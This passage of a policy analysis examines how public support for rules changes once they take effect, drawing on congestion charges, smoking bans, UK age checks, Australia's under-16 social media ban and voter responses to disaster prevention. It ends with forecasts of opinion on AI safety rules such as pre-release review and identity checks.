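People may also come to accept a charge because they think they cannot stop it. The explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts, such as "this charge is terrible" and "I will be paying it for years". Since they see no way to avoid paying, they soften their opinion of the charge.

Eliasson cites a 2007 study by Jens Schade and Markus Baum, which found that respondents were more positive about a road pricing reform if they believed it was inevitable. If that belief caused the rise in support in Stockholm and Gothenburg, opinion should have improved as soon as people were sure that the charge was coming. But support in both cities was at its lowest just before the charge started.

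Support also rose while the future of both charges was still uncertain. Support for Stockholm's charge had risen 19 points by April 2006, although everyone knew a referendum in September would decide whether it returned. In Gothenburg, politicians were only discussing a referendum at the time of the first survey. By the second survey they had decided to hold one, which arguably made the charge less inevitable, yet support was 17 points higher.

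Inevitability better explains the later rise in Stockholm. By December 2007, support had risen another 12 points. By then the referendum was over, all the national parties had promised to respect the result, and the charge was back in force, so opponents had little hope of ending it.

### From a tax to an environmental measure

Another explanation is reframing. People base their view of the charge on a familiar subject they associate with it, and that subject can change. Eliasson argues that the economists' case for a charge won little support in Stockholm because few people have strong feelings about the efficient use of road space. Opponents could easily liken the charge to a tax or a restriction on movement.

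In the mid-1990s, environmentalists took up the idea and it gained committed supporters, but majority opinion did not turn in its favour until about a decade later. Eliasson thinks the association with environmentalism got the charge onto the political agenda but also made it more divisive. After the Social Democrats broke an election promise not to introduce it, both sides argued in moral terms about the environment, fairness and democracy. Between 2004 and 2005, support fell most among car owners who did not expect to pay. Eliasson suggests that anti-car rhetoric may have alienated them. Status quo bias cannot explain that fall, because there was no charge in either year.

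Press coverage became more positive once the trial began. The share of positive newspaper articles rose from 3% to 42%, and the negative share fell from 39% to 22%.

Newspapers reach people who never drive across the boundary, so friendlier coverage could help explain why support rose in every group. But journalists may have been responding to the emptier roads or to a change in public opinion. The figures compare two periods, so they cannot show whether coverage or opinion changed first.

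Opinion settled further after the referendum, when politicians stopped treating the charge as a moral question. The centre-right parties reintroduced the charge they had opposed, and the government earmarked the revenue for a motorway bypass. Eliasson thinks motorists took this to mean that there was nothing wrong with driving, and began to see the charge as a practical way to reduce queues and raise money. He acknowledges that parts of this account are speculative.

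The Gothenburg surveys allow a firmer test of reframing. If people had come to see the charge as an environmental measure instead of a tax, their voting intentions should have depended more on their environmental attitudes and less on their attitudes to tax. Neither Franklin and colleagues nor Hess and Börjesson found such a change, so support can rise by 17 points in a year without reframing. Franklin and colleagues still expect reframing to matter over longer periods, and Hess and Börjesson suggest that Gothenburg's charge may be less popular than Stockholm's partly because people in Gothenburg see it as a way to raise revenue.

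### People forget that they were opposed

More than half of the people who became more positive during the Stockholm trial said they had not changed their minds. Forgetting cannot have caused the rise in support, because each survey asked for people's current opinion. But forgetting may help a rise last, since people who do not remember opposing the charge have no earlier position to defend.

People who do not realise that their opinion has changed cannot explain what changed it, and are likely to give whatever reasons support their present view. Similarly, when Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained status quo bias to participants after their experiments, most accepted that the group had shown it but doubted that they would fall for it themselves. Asking residents why they came to support a policy is therefore a weak test of the bias, and comparing groups that differ in what they pay or believe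 is a better one.

### The objection from Bergen

If people favour whatever exists, support for rush-hour pricing in Bergen should have risen after it became the status quo in 2016, but it did not. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* concludes that status quo bias has limited explanatory power.

One reply, from the same study, is that opinion was probably already "frozen in distinct camps" after thirty years of tolls. This fits Samuelson and Zeckhauser's finding that the bias was weaker when a person strongly preferred one of the options.

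The spread of answers supports the idea of two camps. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, was 2.24 on the 7-point scale. It would have been 2.0 if equal numbers of people had chosen each answer, so the higher figure means that answers were clustered towards the two ends. The median of 4 therefore doesn't show that most people had no strong view.

The most educated respondents, however, became more favourable after the new prices began, by about 0.4 points relative to everyone else, though this result was on the edge of statistical significance. Strong opposition can also fade. In Stockholm, most of the "certain" opposition of 2005 had gone by 2011.

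Bergen may have differed because its opponents had long experience with tolls, while Stockholm's felt strongly about something they had never tried. Eliasson cites social psychology research finding that opinions are more stable when they rest on direct experience and connect to a person's values and other opinions. Bergen's residents may also have seen the toll ring itself as the status quo, in which case a new price gave them nothing new to accept.

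Either reply would also explain why support rose by 37 points after Bergen first introduced tolls in 1986. But researchers suggested that opinion had hardened only after seeing the 2016 result, and they had not measured beforehand how settled people's views were. That explanation is plausible, but evidence from one city is not enough to confirm it.

### Explanations, predictions and evidence

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same city.

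| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better effects than expected | Support rises as beliefs about benefits and harms improve | Explains a minority of the rise in Stockholm and at most about a tenth in Gothenburg |
| Loss aversion | People who both pay and gain change most; payments matter less after the start | Weak: people who never paid changed about as much, and payments mattered equally before and after in Gothenburg |
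| Status quo acceptance | Support rises in all groups once the charge exists, without new beliefs | Moderate but indirect: fits Stockholm and Gothenburg, where it is a remainder; no rise in Bergen in 2016; mixed results in the experiment by Moleman and colleagues |
| Inevitability | Support rises once people are sure the charge will come or stay | Weak for the first year, when referendums were pending; plausible for Stockholm after 2006 |
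| Reframing | Different attitudes begin to influence support | Not found in Gothenburg's first year; plausible in Stockholm, where press coverage changed sharply |
| Shifts in related attitudes | Support follows changing views on tax, the environment and pricing | About 11% of the change in Gothenburg, possibly part of a wider political trend |
| Forgetting | People under-report how far their own opinion has moved | Good evidence that it happens, but it cannot cause a rise; it may help one last |

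## What happened to opinion on other rules once people lived under them

If people tend to accept whatever rule is in place, support should rise for other rules as well as congestion charges. The closest parallels to user-facing AI safety rules are digital rules that show users a check or a refusal on screen. Online age checks in the UK and Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s both started with large majorities in favour. Support in general surveys then stayed roughly level or fell slightly, and many people got round the rules.

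### Smoking bans and carbon taxes

New York's ban on smoking in bars and other indoor workplaces, which Mayor Michael Bloomberg proposed in 2002, is the case most often cited alongside congestion charges. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* says New Yorkers went from strongly opposing the ban to being satisfied with it, but gives no poll figures.

The evidence from Ireland is better. In a study published in 2006, Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed Irish smokers shortly before the March 2004 ban on smoking in pubs and other workplaces, and again about nine months after it. Support for a total ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs and from 45% to 77% for restaurants. Smokers bore the main burden of the rule, so their change of opinion is as striking as that of Stockholm's frequent payers. Customers can also smell the benefit of a smoking ban on the first evening.

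British Columbia's carbon tax, introduced in July 2008, is a less encouraging precedent. Brian Murray and Nicholas Rivers reported in a 2015 review that most people opposed the tax at first but the public generally supported it three years later. The province nevertheless abolished the tax for consumers on April 1, 2025, the same day Canada's federal government cut its own consumer carbon charge to zero.

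The federal charge began at C$20 a tonne in 2019 and had reached C$80 by 2024. The government returned most of the money to households as rebates. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed the same Canadians before, during and after the charge was introduced, and found in 2022 that awareness of the rebates was low and that people greatly underestimated them. Drivers saw the charge as part of the price of petrol, while the rebate arrived separately. The price also kept rising, so people never had a fixed arrangement to get used to. Gothenburg's charge lost support after a price rise too.

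### Online age checks in the United Kingdom

Since July 25, 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites, and other services that carry content harmful to children, to check users' ages by methods such as a face scan. The polling firm YouGov asked about the checks the day before they began, six days after, and about eight months after. The figures below include "don't know" answers.

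| | July 24, 2025 | July 31, 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the checks | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| Think they will be effective at keeping under-18s from pornography | 34% | 24% | 28% |
| Have encountered the checks | | 26% | 34% |

Support for age verification fell when the rule started and then partly recovered, whereas support for congestion charges was usually lowest just before they began. Some of the movement on age verification may be due to changes in the survey questions. YouGov's *How have Britons reacted to age verification* notes that the first survey mentioned only "pornography websites", while the second asked about sites that "may contain pornographic material". The third added mature and potentially harmful material.

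In the third survey, YouGov also tried a version of the question that left out any reference to recent rules and said that all visitors would have to verify their age. Support was 79% with this wording and 75% with the original, and strong support was 60% and 49%. The four-point gap in support is almost as large as the five-point fall since before the launch, so experience could have had almost no lasting effect on support. The result also suggests that people do not turn against age checks when told that adults must go through them. But the question did not mention face scans or identity documents, which might matter more.

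Only 34% of respondents believed the checks would be effective before the launch, and that share later fell. YouGov's article gives the latest figure as 28% in its text but 31% in its summary. Even among supporters, 54% expected the checks to be ineffective. Many people evidently support the rule because they think it is right to have one, so few of them may withdraw their support if the results are disappointing.

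People who had encountered the checks were less favourable, with 63% in support. Since they made up 34% of the sample and total support was 75%, support among everyone else must have been about 81%:

0.34 × 63 + 0.66 × 81 ≈ 75

This 18-point gap does not show that encountering the checks made people less supportive. Half of all men had encountered them, compared with a third of the public, and men were less supportive in general. Among men alone, the gap falls to 12 points, with support at 57% among those who had encountered the checks and an implied 69% among those who had not. Some of the remaining gap may exist because people who visit such sites already disliked the rule before it started. Only a panel that follows the same people over time could separate these causes, and YouGov's figures come from separate surveys. Among Gen Z and millennial men who had encountered the checks, 47% supported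 them and 48% opposed them.

People can also support the rule without being willing to comply with it. Ipsos (2025) surveyed 2,196 people aged 16 to 75 in the first week of August. *Britons back Online Safety Act's age checks* reports that 69% supported the checks, but only 14% said they would submit proof of age to a pornography site and 19% to a dating app.

Many users did get around the checks. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a device appear to be in another country, where the check does not apply. Daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the checks to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August 2025, according to figures from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reported by The Independent. By November the number had fallen to 900,000, according to the UK government's *Children's circumvention behaviours online*. That was still about 250,000 more than before the checks,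 though it is unclear how many were children and how many were adults who did not want to prove their age.

Other people changed sites. Pornhub said its UK visitors had fallen by 77%, while Ofcom found that visits to pornography sites in general had fallen by almost a third, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. VPN users and people who moved to sites that ignored the law probably account for some of the difference. A survey of 1,397 pornography users for the child-protection charity Lucy Faithfull Foundation found that 45% had visited sites without compliant checks, though some of them may not have been trying to avoid a check (*Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn*, 2026).

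An easy way out may help keep a rule popular, because the people who object most can avoid the rule instead of campaigning against it. Stockholm's drivers had no such way out. If the UK stopped people using VPNs to get around age checks, support for the checks could fall among current VPN users. In spring 2026, half of Britons told YouGov that under-18s should not be allowed to use VPNs, and 18% disagreed, but the government dropped its plan to restrict VPNs that July. Stan (2026) reports in *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* that the government's own research found that children used VPNs mainly for privacy.

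### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since December 10, 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty.

Support for Australia's under-16 social media ban rose before it began. A YouGov poll found 77% in favour and 23% against in November 2024, up from 61% in favour that August (Beaumont, 2024, *Under-16 social media ban supported by 77% as economic sentiment lifts*). The November figures add up to 100%, so they leave out anyone undecided. When the ban started, 79% of 1,598 adults supported it, according to Monash University's *4 in 5 Australian adults support social media ban for kids*. There does not appear to be a comparable poll of all adults from after the ban started.

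The same parents were surveyed before the ban and three months into it, which is better evidence than most cities have for their congestion charges. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports surveys of 803 parents of children aged 10 to 15, in November and December 2025 and again in March and April 2026. Both surveys asked how far, if at all, parents supported "the introduction of the new social media law". Support went from 68.6% to 68.1% and opposition from 23.1% to 21.1%, and neither change was statistically significant. The published figures do not show how many parents switched sides in each direction.

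This result counts against the idea that rules gain support simply by existing. Almost a third of parents were not yet in favour, so support had plenty of room to rise, and the survey was large enough to detect a rise the size of Gothenburg's. The survey was also not obviously too early, since support in Stockholm had already risen sharply after about the same length of time.

One possible reason is that many families had hardly experienced the ban. The share of children with at least one restricted account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, a drop of only about a fifth. Of the children who still had accounts, 50.2% said this was because the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it was because the platform had wrongly estimated their age. Many had also avoided the ban deliberately, as 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over, but few had needed a VPN.

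More children use the platforms than have accounts, because they can watch without logging in or borrow a login. A University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 found that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Depending on the platform, between 15% and 19% of adolescents had used a fake account and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's. A survey by the research company Pureprofile, *Australia's Under-16s Social Media Ban* (2026), put continued use at 78% after six months. It also found that 31% of children had had their face scanned, and that about half of those passed as over 16.

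The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit whose members include large internet companies, also surveyed Australians before and after the ban, with funding from Disney and TikTok. In October 2025, 38% of 1,000 children agreed with the statement "I support a social media ban for children under the age of 16" (Family Online Safety Institute, 2025). By March and April 2026, 43% of children supported the ban, while support among parents had gone from 65% to 66%, according to Biometric Update's *FOSI reports suggest support growing for Australia's social media age minimum*. With about 1,000 children in each survey, the five-point rise among children only just exceeds the margin of error.

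The children in those surveys were aged 10 to 17, so some were too old for the ban to affect them, which matters because opinion differs sharply by age. *More young people like social media ban than oppose it* (Dudley-Nicholson) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people aged 12 to 24, three months after the ban started. Supporters outnumbered opponents overall, but more than half of those the ban directly affected opposed it.

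Beliefs about the effects of Australia's social media ban changed far more than support for it did. Before the ban started, 42% of parents and 33% of children were confident that it would improve children's mental health. Afterwards, 62% of parents and 58% of children agreed that it was helping, according to the Family Online Safety Institute's *Australia social media ban* (2026). The share of children worried about losing connection and support fell from 56% to 39%. Parents' support for the ban rose by only one point. In Stockholm, by contrast, support had risen by far more than belief in the charge's benefits.

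Mental health probably did not improve that much. In the eSafety Commissioner's survey, 65.4% of children said the ban had no impact on them, and most reported little or no change in their wellbeing. People may have been describing what they thought was happening to other children. The ban did change those impressions. The share of children who said most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share of parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%.

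Belief that the ban works is harder to track among adults in general. Pureprofile's *Australians affected by the under-16 social media ban support it* (2025) found that, before the ban began, 74% of a sample of parents, teachers and young people doubted it would work. In January 2026, 59% of 1,070 adults told YouGov that it had been effective so far. The samples and questions differed too much to establish that doubters had changed their minds.

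Australian support could still fall if platforms enforced the ban properly, because more families would have to deal with a closed account and more adults might have to prove their age. The law also faces a challenge in the High Court. Carson and Stone (2026) suggest in *Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents* that the ban's popularity may be outpacing the evidence that it works.

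### Cookie notices in Europe

Europeans have lived with cookie notices for much longer. An amendment to EU law adopted in 2009 requires websites to get consent for most tracking cookies, and the General Data Protection Regulation tightened the standard for consent in 2018. Pollsters do not appear to have asked Europeans the same question about the notices before and after either change, so nobody can say whether familiarity made the notices more acceptable.

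Research on behaviour suggests that many people click whatever makes a consent notice disappear fastest. In a small experiment that Midas Nouwens and colleagues published in 2020, removing the "reject" button from the notice's first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. People who accept everything to reach an article lose the protection the rule was meant to provide.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to reduce the number of consent notices, which politicians evidently still saw as a nuisance after more than a decade. Companies caused part of that nuisance, because they chose how to ask for consent and often gained when users gave up. An AI developer that had to run identity checks could likewise make them quick or tedious, and users might blame the law for the company's design.

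### Italy's ChatGPT block and age limits on chatbots

Italy is the clearest case of people losing access to an AI system they already used. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing privacy and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it on April 28, after adding privacy information and asking users to confirm their age.

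No one appears to have polled Italians on the same question before and after the block, but David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied its effect on behaviour. They used the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways round the block and use of Tor, a browser that hides a user's location, rose significantly. The quick recovery suggests that many programmers found a way round the block or another way to work, which would have left them with less reason to demand its end. The block lasted only four weeks, so it provides little evidence about whether people would get used to a permanent restriction.

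Age limits on chatbots are newer still. Australia's codes took effect in March 2026, and New York's law has yet to start. The company Character.AI voluntarily stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. No published survey series compares support for any of these limits before and after they took effect. The eSafety Commissioner's survey found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots between late 2025 and March–April 2026, so there was no clear sign that the account ban had led them to use chatbots more. In the UK, a government survey by Savanta asked parents and young people about chatbots as well as social media, and could serve as a baseline if ministers restrict chatbots.

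The table sets out the cases side by side. "DK" again stands for "don't know".

| Rule | Support before | Support after | Wording | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish smoking ban in pubs, smokers only | 13%, shortly before March 2004 | 46%, about nine months after | Total ban in pubs | No figure |
| British Columbia carbon tax | Majority against, 2008 | General support after three years; abolished for consumers in 2025 | Varied | No figure |
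| UK age checks | 80%, July 2025, DK counted | 69% after six days, 75% after about eight months, DK counted | Became broader | About 250,000 more daily VPN users by November 2025 |
| Australian account ban, parents | 68.6%, November–December 2025, DK excluded | 68.1%, March–April 2026, DK excluded | Same | 42.1% of children still had a restricted account |
| Australian account ban, children aged 10 to 17 | 38%, October 2025 | 43%, March–April 2026 | Support for a ban for under-16s | As above |
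| Australian account ban, all adults | 79%, December 2025 | No figure | Support for the ban | As above |
| Cookie notices | No figure | No figure | None | Many users accept everything to dismiss the notice |
| Italy's ChatGPT block | No figure | No figure | None | More use of tools to get round it |
| Chatbot age limits in force | No comparable figure | No figure | None | No figure |

### The thermostatic model

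Political scientists have a well-tested theory that seems to contradict the history of congestion charges. According to the thermostatic model, which Christopher Wlezien set out in 1995, people ask for less of a policy as they get more of it, much as a thermostat stops calling for heat when the room warms up. In its simplest form:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of the policy that the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is how much more it asks for. If P rises and P* stays the same, R falls by the same amount.

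Researchers can't observe P* directly, so they estimate how R varies with actual policy and with other conditions that should affect what people want, such as foreign threats in the case of defence. If R falls when policy increases and those conditions are held constant, the public is behaving like a thermostat. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence spending and on several kinds of social spending. In 1980, more than half of Americans thought the country spent too little on defence, but far fewer did a few years into President Reagan's military build-up. In a 2010 book, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found similar responses in Britain and Canada, though not in every policy area. People can respond to a change in policy only if they notice it.

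The model describes whether people want more or less of a policy, whereas surveys on congestion charges mostly measured support for a particular scheme. The two can change differently. Suppose the strictness of AI regulation runs from 0 to 10, a new rule raises it from 2 to 5, and each person prefers whichever of those two levels is closer to her ideal.

| Ideal strictness | Before the rule | After the rule | Prefers 5 to 2? |
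|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Wants 4 more | Wants 1 more | Yes |
| 4 | Wants 2 more | Wants 1 less | Yes |
| 3 | Wants 1 more | Wants 2 less | No |

In a hypothetical group of three people, everyone wants stricter regulation before a rule takes effect. Afterwards only one still does, and the other two think regulation has gone too far. Yet two of the three preferred the rule to the old arrangement from the start, and the same two would vote to keep it. If the third person then came to support the rule because of status quo bias, support would rise to 100% while demand for more regulation stayed low. Stockholm may have been in a similar position in 2013, since far more residents supported the existing congestion charge than wanted to extend it.

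The digital rules do not yet provide a proper test, because the surveys did not repeat the same question about demand for further regulation over time. That demand was still strong after the rules began. In YouGov's January 2026 survey, 58% of Australian adults said stronger rules for technology companies would make the ban more effective. In the UK, 76% of parents in Savanta's survey agreed with a ban on social media for under-16s, which the government plans to introduce in 2027, according to Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026). If people think age checks don't work, they may feel little better protected, and the model would then not predict a fall in their demand for regulation.

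When pollsters ask about AI policy, their most common question is whether the government is doing too much or too little, and most Americans currently answer "too little". Under the thermostatic model, the share giving that answer should fall once people notice strong AI rules in force. Opponents could present the fall as a backlash, but a forecaster could only check that claim with a separate question about whether people want to keep each rule.

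## Predicting how opinion on a particular AI safety rule would move

Support for most first-time congestion charges rose within a year, while support for online age checks and Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s stayed roughly level or fell slightly. A forecaster can estimate which pattern support for an AI safety rule will follow by asking five questions before the rule takes effect.

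### Five questions about a rule

1. Will ordinary people notice the rule? Nobody gets used to a rule they have never heard of. Stockholm's charge made headlines almost daily for four years, as Eliasson notes, and drivers also saw it on their bills. If few people will notice a rule, the best forecast is no change.
2. Do they bear a cost themselves? A cost gives people a reason to object, though support may recover if they had feared something worse. People find it easier to get used to a small, fixed cost than to one that keeps growing.
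3. Will they see a benefit and credit it to the rule? Better effects than expected explained at most a third of the typical first-year rise for congestion charges. The lack of a visible benefit therefore makes a rise less likely but does not rule it out.
4. Can people avoid the rule, or can opponents easily reverse it? An easy way round keeps objectors quiet, but it also means they never get used to complying. People also have less reason to treat a rule as settled if it could be gone next year.
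5. Is opinion already fixed along party or group lines? If people took sides long ago, as they probably had in Bergen by 2016, experience is less likely to change their minds.

These questions come from the earlier cases, so fitting those cases well does not test them. They need testing on rules that have not taken effect yet.

In the United States, opinion on AI is still only loosely tied to party, and Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party is better at handling it. However, 67% disapprove of President Trump's performance on AI, and he opposes a slowdown. If he campaigned against a rule, opinion on it could soon follow party loyalty.

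### Harm that does not happen

Drivers in Stockholm could see emptier roads as soon as the congestion charge began, but voters would not see a disaster that an AI safety rule had prevented. Most years would probably pass without a disaster even if there were no rule, so a year without one would give voters very little evidence that the rule works.

Governments also get little credit from voters for preparing for floods and hurricanes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in almost every US county at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, brought no measurable gain in votes, although each dollar prevented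 about $15 of future damage. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters ignored preparedness projects. Voters ignored even those that a president started and finished within one term, so the problem was not simply that a later president got the credit. Voters also rewarded large projects no more than small ones. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Voters may also ignore preparedness because they cannot see how bad a flood would have been without defences, but Healy and Malhotra could not isolate this explanation in their data.

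The pattern also holds outside the United States. In *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, Morvan and Paty (2024) studied French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020, and found that prevention plans softened the effect of disasters on municipal budgets but voters did not reward the mayors for them. But visible help can win lasting support. A study quoted in Washington Monthly's *The lasting electoral effects of natural disaster responses* (2011) estimated that the response to the 2002 Elbe flood gained Germany's governing party seven points in affected areas in that year's election, and that a quarter of the gain lasted beyond it.

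### Voters may want prevention without rewarding it

Votes for a president are an indirect measure of what people think of flood defences. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked 2,932 American adults directly whether they would put prevention or relief first, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's standing about three times as much as spending more on relief.

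Survey answers have no direct consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 that legislatures had called and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums called by state legislatures over a similar period. Some of these votes followed a disaster, when support may have been unusually high.

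Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters fail to reward prevention because they don't hear about it. Their respondents knew what each governor had spent, but real voters rarely do. Politicians may make this worse by saying little about prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief.

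Voters may also fail to reward prevention because they doubt that it works. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked 810 people in flood-prone southern Malawi to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates. Candidates won less support for work on a preparedness plan than for work on relief. But when respondents learned that a plan had limited the damage, they rewarded that result about as much as a donation of relief funds to the village. Few real voters receive such clear information about a disaster plan.

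Voters can even have a sensible reason to distrust spending on prevention. In Gailmard and Patty's model in *Preventing Prevention* (2019), voters are fully rational but cannot observe politicians' motives. They know that the government spends too little on prevention, yet they would punish a politician who spent more. Hartmann explains that corrupt politicians in the model can profit from prevention projects, so a large budget looks suspicious. An AI company that lobbied for costly safety rules could arouse similar suspicion. In Verasight's June survey, 43% of Americans said that the rules AI companies propose are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said they are designed mainly to protect the public.

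This research suggests that people can strongly favour an AI safety rule before it takes effect without favouring it more when it works without their noticing. That would fit the large majorities that already support many rules, and it gives little reason to expect support to rise further.

### What happens if people see no benefit

Under loss aversion, people who bear some burden from a rule and see no benefit in it stay opposed, however small the burden. If they instead accept whatever exists, they can stop opposing the rule, as long as its burden is smaller than s, the advantage they give to any existing arrangement. If s is 1, a person would come to accept an identity check with a burden of 0.2 but would still oppose a delay with a burden of 3. The evidence from congestion charges fits acceptance better than loss aversion, so small burdens matter less to the forecast than large ones.

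A rule could also lose support under loss aversion. Suppose a person expects a gain of 2 and a loss of 0.5 from a rule. If she counts losses twice as heavily as gains, she favours introducing it, because 2 is more than twice 0.5. If a quiet year persuades her that the rule does nothing, her perceived gain falls to zero and loss aversion no longer gives her a reason to keep it. Acceptance would still lead her to keep it, because 0.5 is less than 1.

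### Can governments make the benefit visible?

Governments could publish evidence that a rule works. If a reviewer found that a new model would help people build a weapon, and the developer fixed the fault before release, the public could credit the rule with preventing a specific harm. An incident report is less helpful because it describes something that went wrong. A new reporting duty may also make incidents seem more common simply because companies have started to report them.

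Information about prevention can change opinion. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) reports experiments in which facts about the effectiveness and cost of disaster preparedness changed Americans' support for it, with similar effects across parties. Personal experience of a disaster made no consistent difference. Accounts of congestion charges usually say almost the opposite, that experience persuades people more than information does.

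Facts about risk may affect opinion less than facts about a particular success. Friedman argues in *Priorities for Preventive Action* that Americans' priorities among public risks depend mainly on whom they think deserves protection and where they think government should intervene, and less on mistakes about the size of the risk. A table of test scores would not settle either question. People may also distrust results that companies publish about themselves, so an independent reviewer's findings would probably be more persuasive.

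News of failures can influence politicians as well as voters. In *Local news and the electoral incentive to invest in infrastructure*, Mullin describes an experiment with more than 650 elected local officials in the United States. Reading about infrastructure failures made them more willing to support a costly repair, but only if they had faced an opponent at their last election. Incident reports could therefore help keep a rule in place without changing public support for it.

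Publicity can fade, though. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra report both figures. The difference between the questions exaggerates the fall, but concern had clearly weakened.

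Involving people in prevention may be a more lasting approach. In the late 1990s the US disaster agency, FEMA, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the governing Democrats' vote share held up about two points better in these communities' counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

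Support could also rise without any visible benefit if a rule turned out to be less of a burden than people had expected. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a help page for users of the company's chatbot, says that a check typically takes less than five minutes. Someone who had dreaded a long procedure might be relieved. But most polls on AI rules have not mentioned any personal burden, so many supporters may not have expected one and could find the first check an unpleasant surprise. In the UK, support for age checks fell in their first week.

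### Rules that people barely experience, or already support

Most people never directly experience rules that apply to AI companies. In a Verasight survey taken more than five months after California's disclosure law took effect, 56% of respondents said they knew too little about a dispute over a model's safety to have an opinion. People can't get used to a law they don't know exists, so if support for such a law changes, the cause is more likely to be news about AI in general.

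A rule that starts near 90% support also has far more supporters to lose than opponents to win over. Suppose that, in the first year, 30% of opponents come to support the rule and 5% of supporters turn against it. These rates are invented and favor the rule, but support would still fall slightly, because the rule would lose about 4.5 percentage points and gain at most about 3.

- Starting at 34%, support rises by 0.30 × 66 − 0.05 × 34, or about 18 points.
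- Starting at 89%, support changes by 0.30 × 11 − 0.05 × 89, or about −1 point.

The first result is close to Stockholm's actual rise of 19 points. With the same rates of switching, support for any rule would fall if it started above about 86%, so a slight fall in support for a very popular rule is not evidence of a backlash.

### Six predictions

The six predictions below are judgements, not calculations. They compare the last poll before a rule starts with a poll a year later that uses the same wording and counts "don't know" answers. "No change" means movement of five points or less. High confidence means about an 80% chance of being right, moderate about 60% and low about 45%. All six assume no major AI disaster during the year.

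| Rule | Do people notice it? | Do they bear a cost? | Do they see a benefit? | Can they avoid or reverse it? | Is opinion fixed? | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety tests | Rarely | No | Rarely | Little reason to | No | No change | High |
| Review before release | Only if it causes delays | Not directly | Only if a reviewer publicises a serious fault | Little reason to | No | No change | Moderate |
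| Delayed release of the strongest models | Yes, if others have them | Yes | No | Partly, through foreign models | Could become so | Fall | Low |
| Identity checks for risky capabilities | Those who are checked do | Yes, usually small | No | Partly, by using other models | No | No change, after an early fall | Moderate |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Sometimes | Yes, if a harmless request fails | No | Often | No | No change | Moderate |
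| Pause on larger training runs | Yes, through the news | Little at first | No | Easy to reverse | Likely to become so | Rise | Low |

Opinion on published safety tests is the easiest to predict. Support starts at 89% when the survey question has no "don't know" option, the rule doesn't directly burden users, and few people will read the results. A scandal over falsified tests could change opinion, but people might demand stricter rules rather than an end to publication.

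The prediction for review before release is similar as long as reviews are quick. Confidence is lower because a single long review of a popular product would make the rule affect users directly. Support is also lower when pollsters count undecided people (71% for mandatory testing), so it has somewhat more room to rise. It could rise if a reviewer caught a serious fault and said so publicly.

A rule that regularly delayed the strongest models would be harder to get used to, because each new release would give people another delay to complain about. Customers would notice most if people abroad already had the model, and companies would have an incentive to tell them what they were missing. The fall in support could be limited because users would keep the models they already had, and waiting for a new model should bother them less than losing one. Most Americans also accept slower development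 in return for safety rules, at least in the abstract.

Some identity checks already exist as company policy, and they give some idea of how a legal requirement would work. Anthropic asks for government photo identification, and sometimes a live selfie, before users can access certain capabilities. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the company said a policy change in July affected only a small subset of users, whose accounts it had flagged. A law that reached equally few people could hardly change national opinion much.

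The people it did reach might be much less favourable. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) collected complaints from users who said they would rather cancel than verify their identity. *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, quoted a user who proposed switching to a local model, which runs on a person's own computer. These complaints come from people who chose to post them, so they show what users object to but not how many object.

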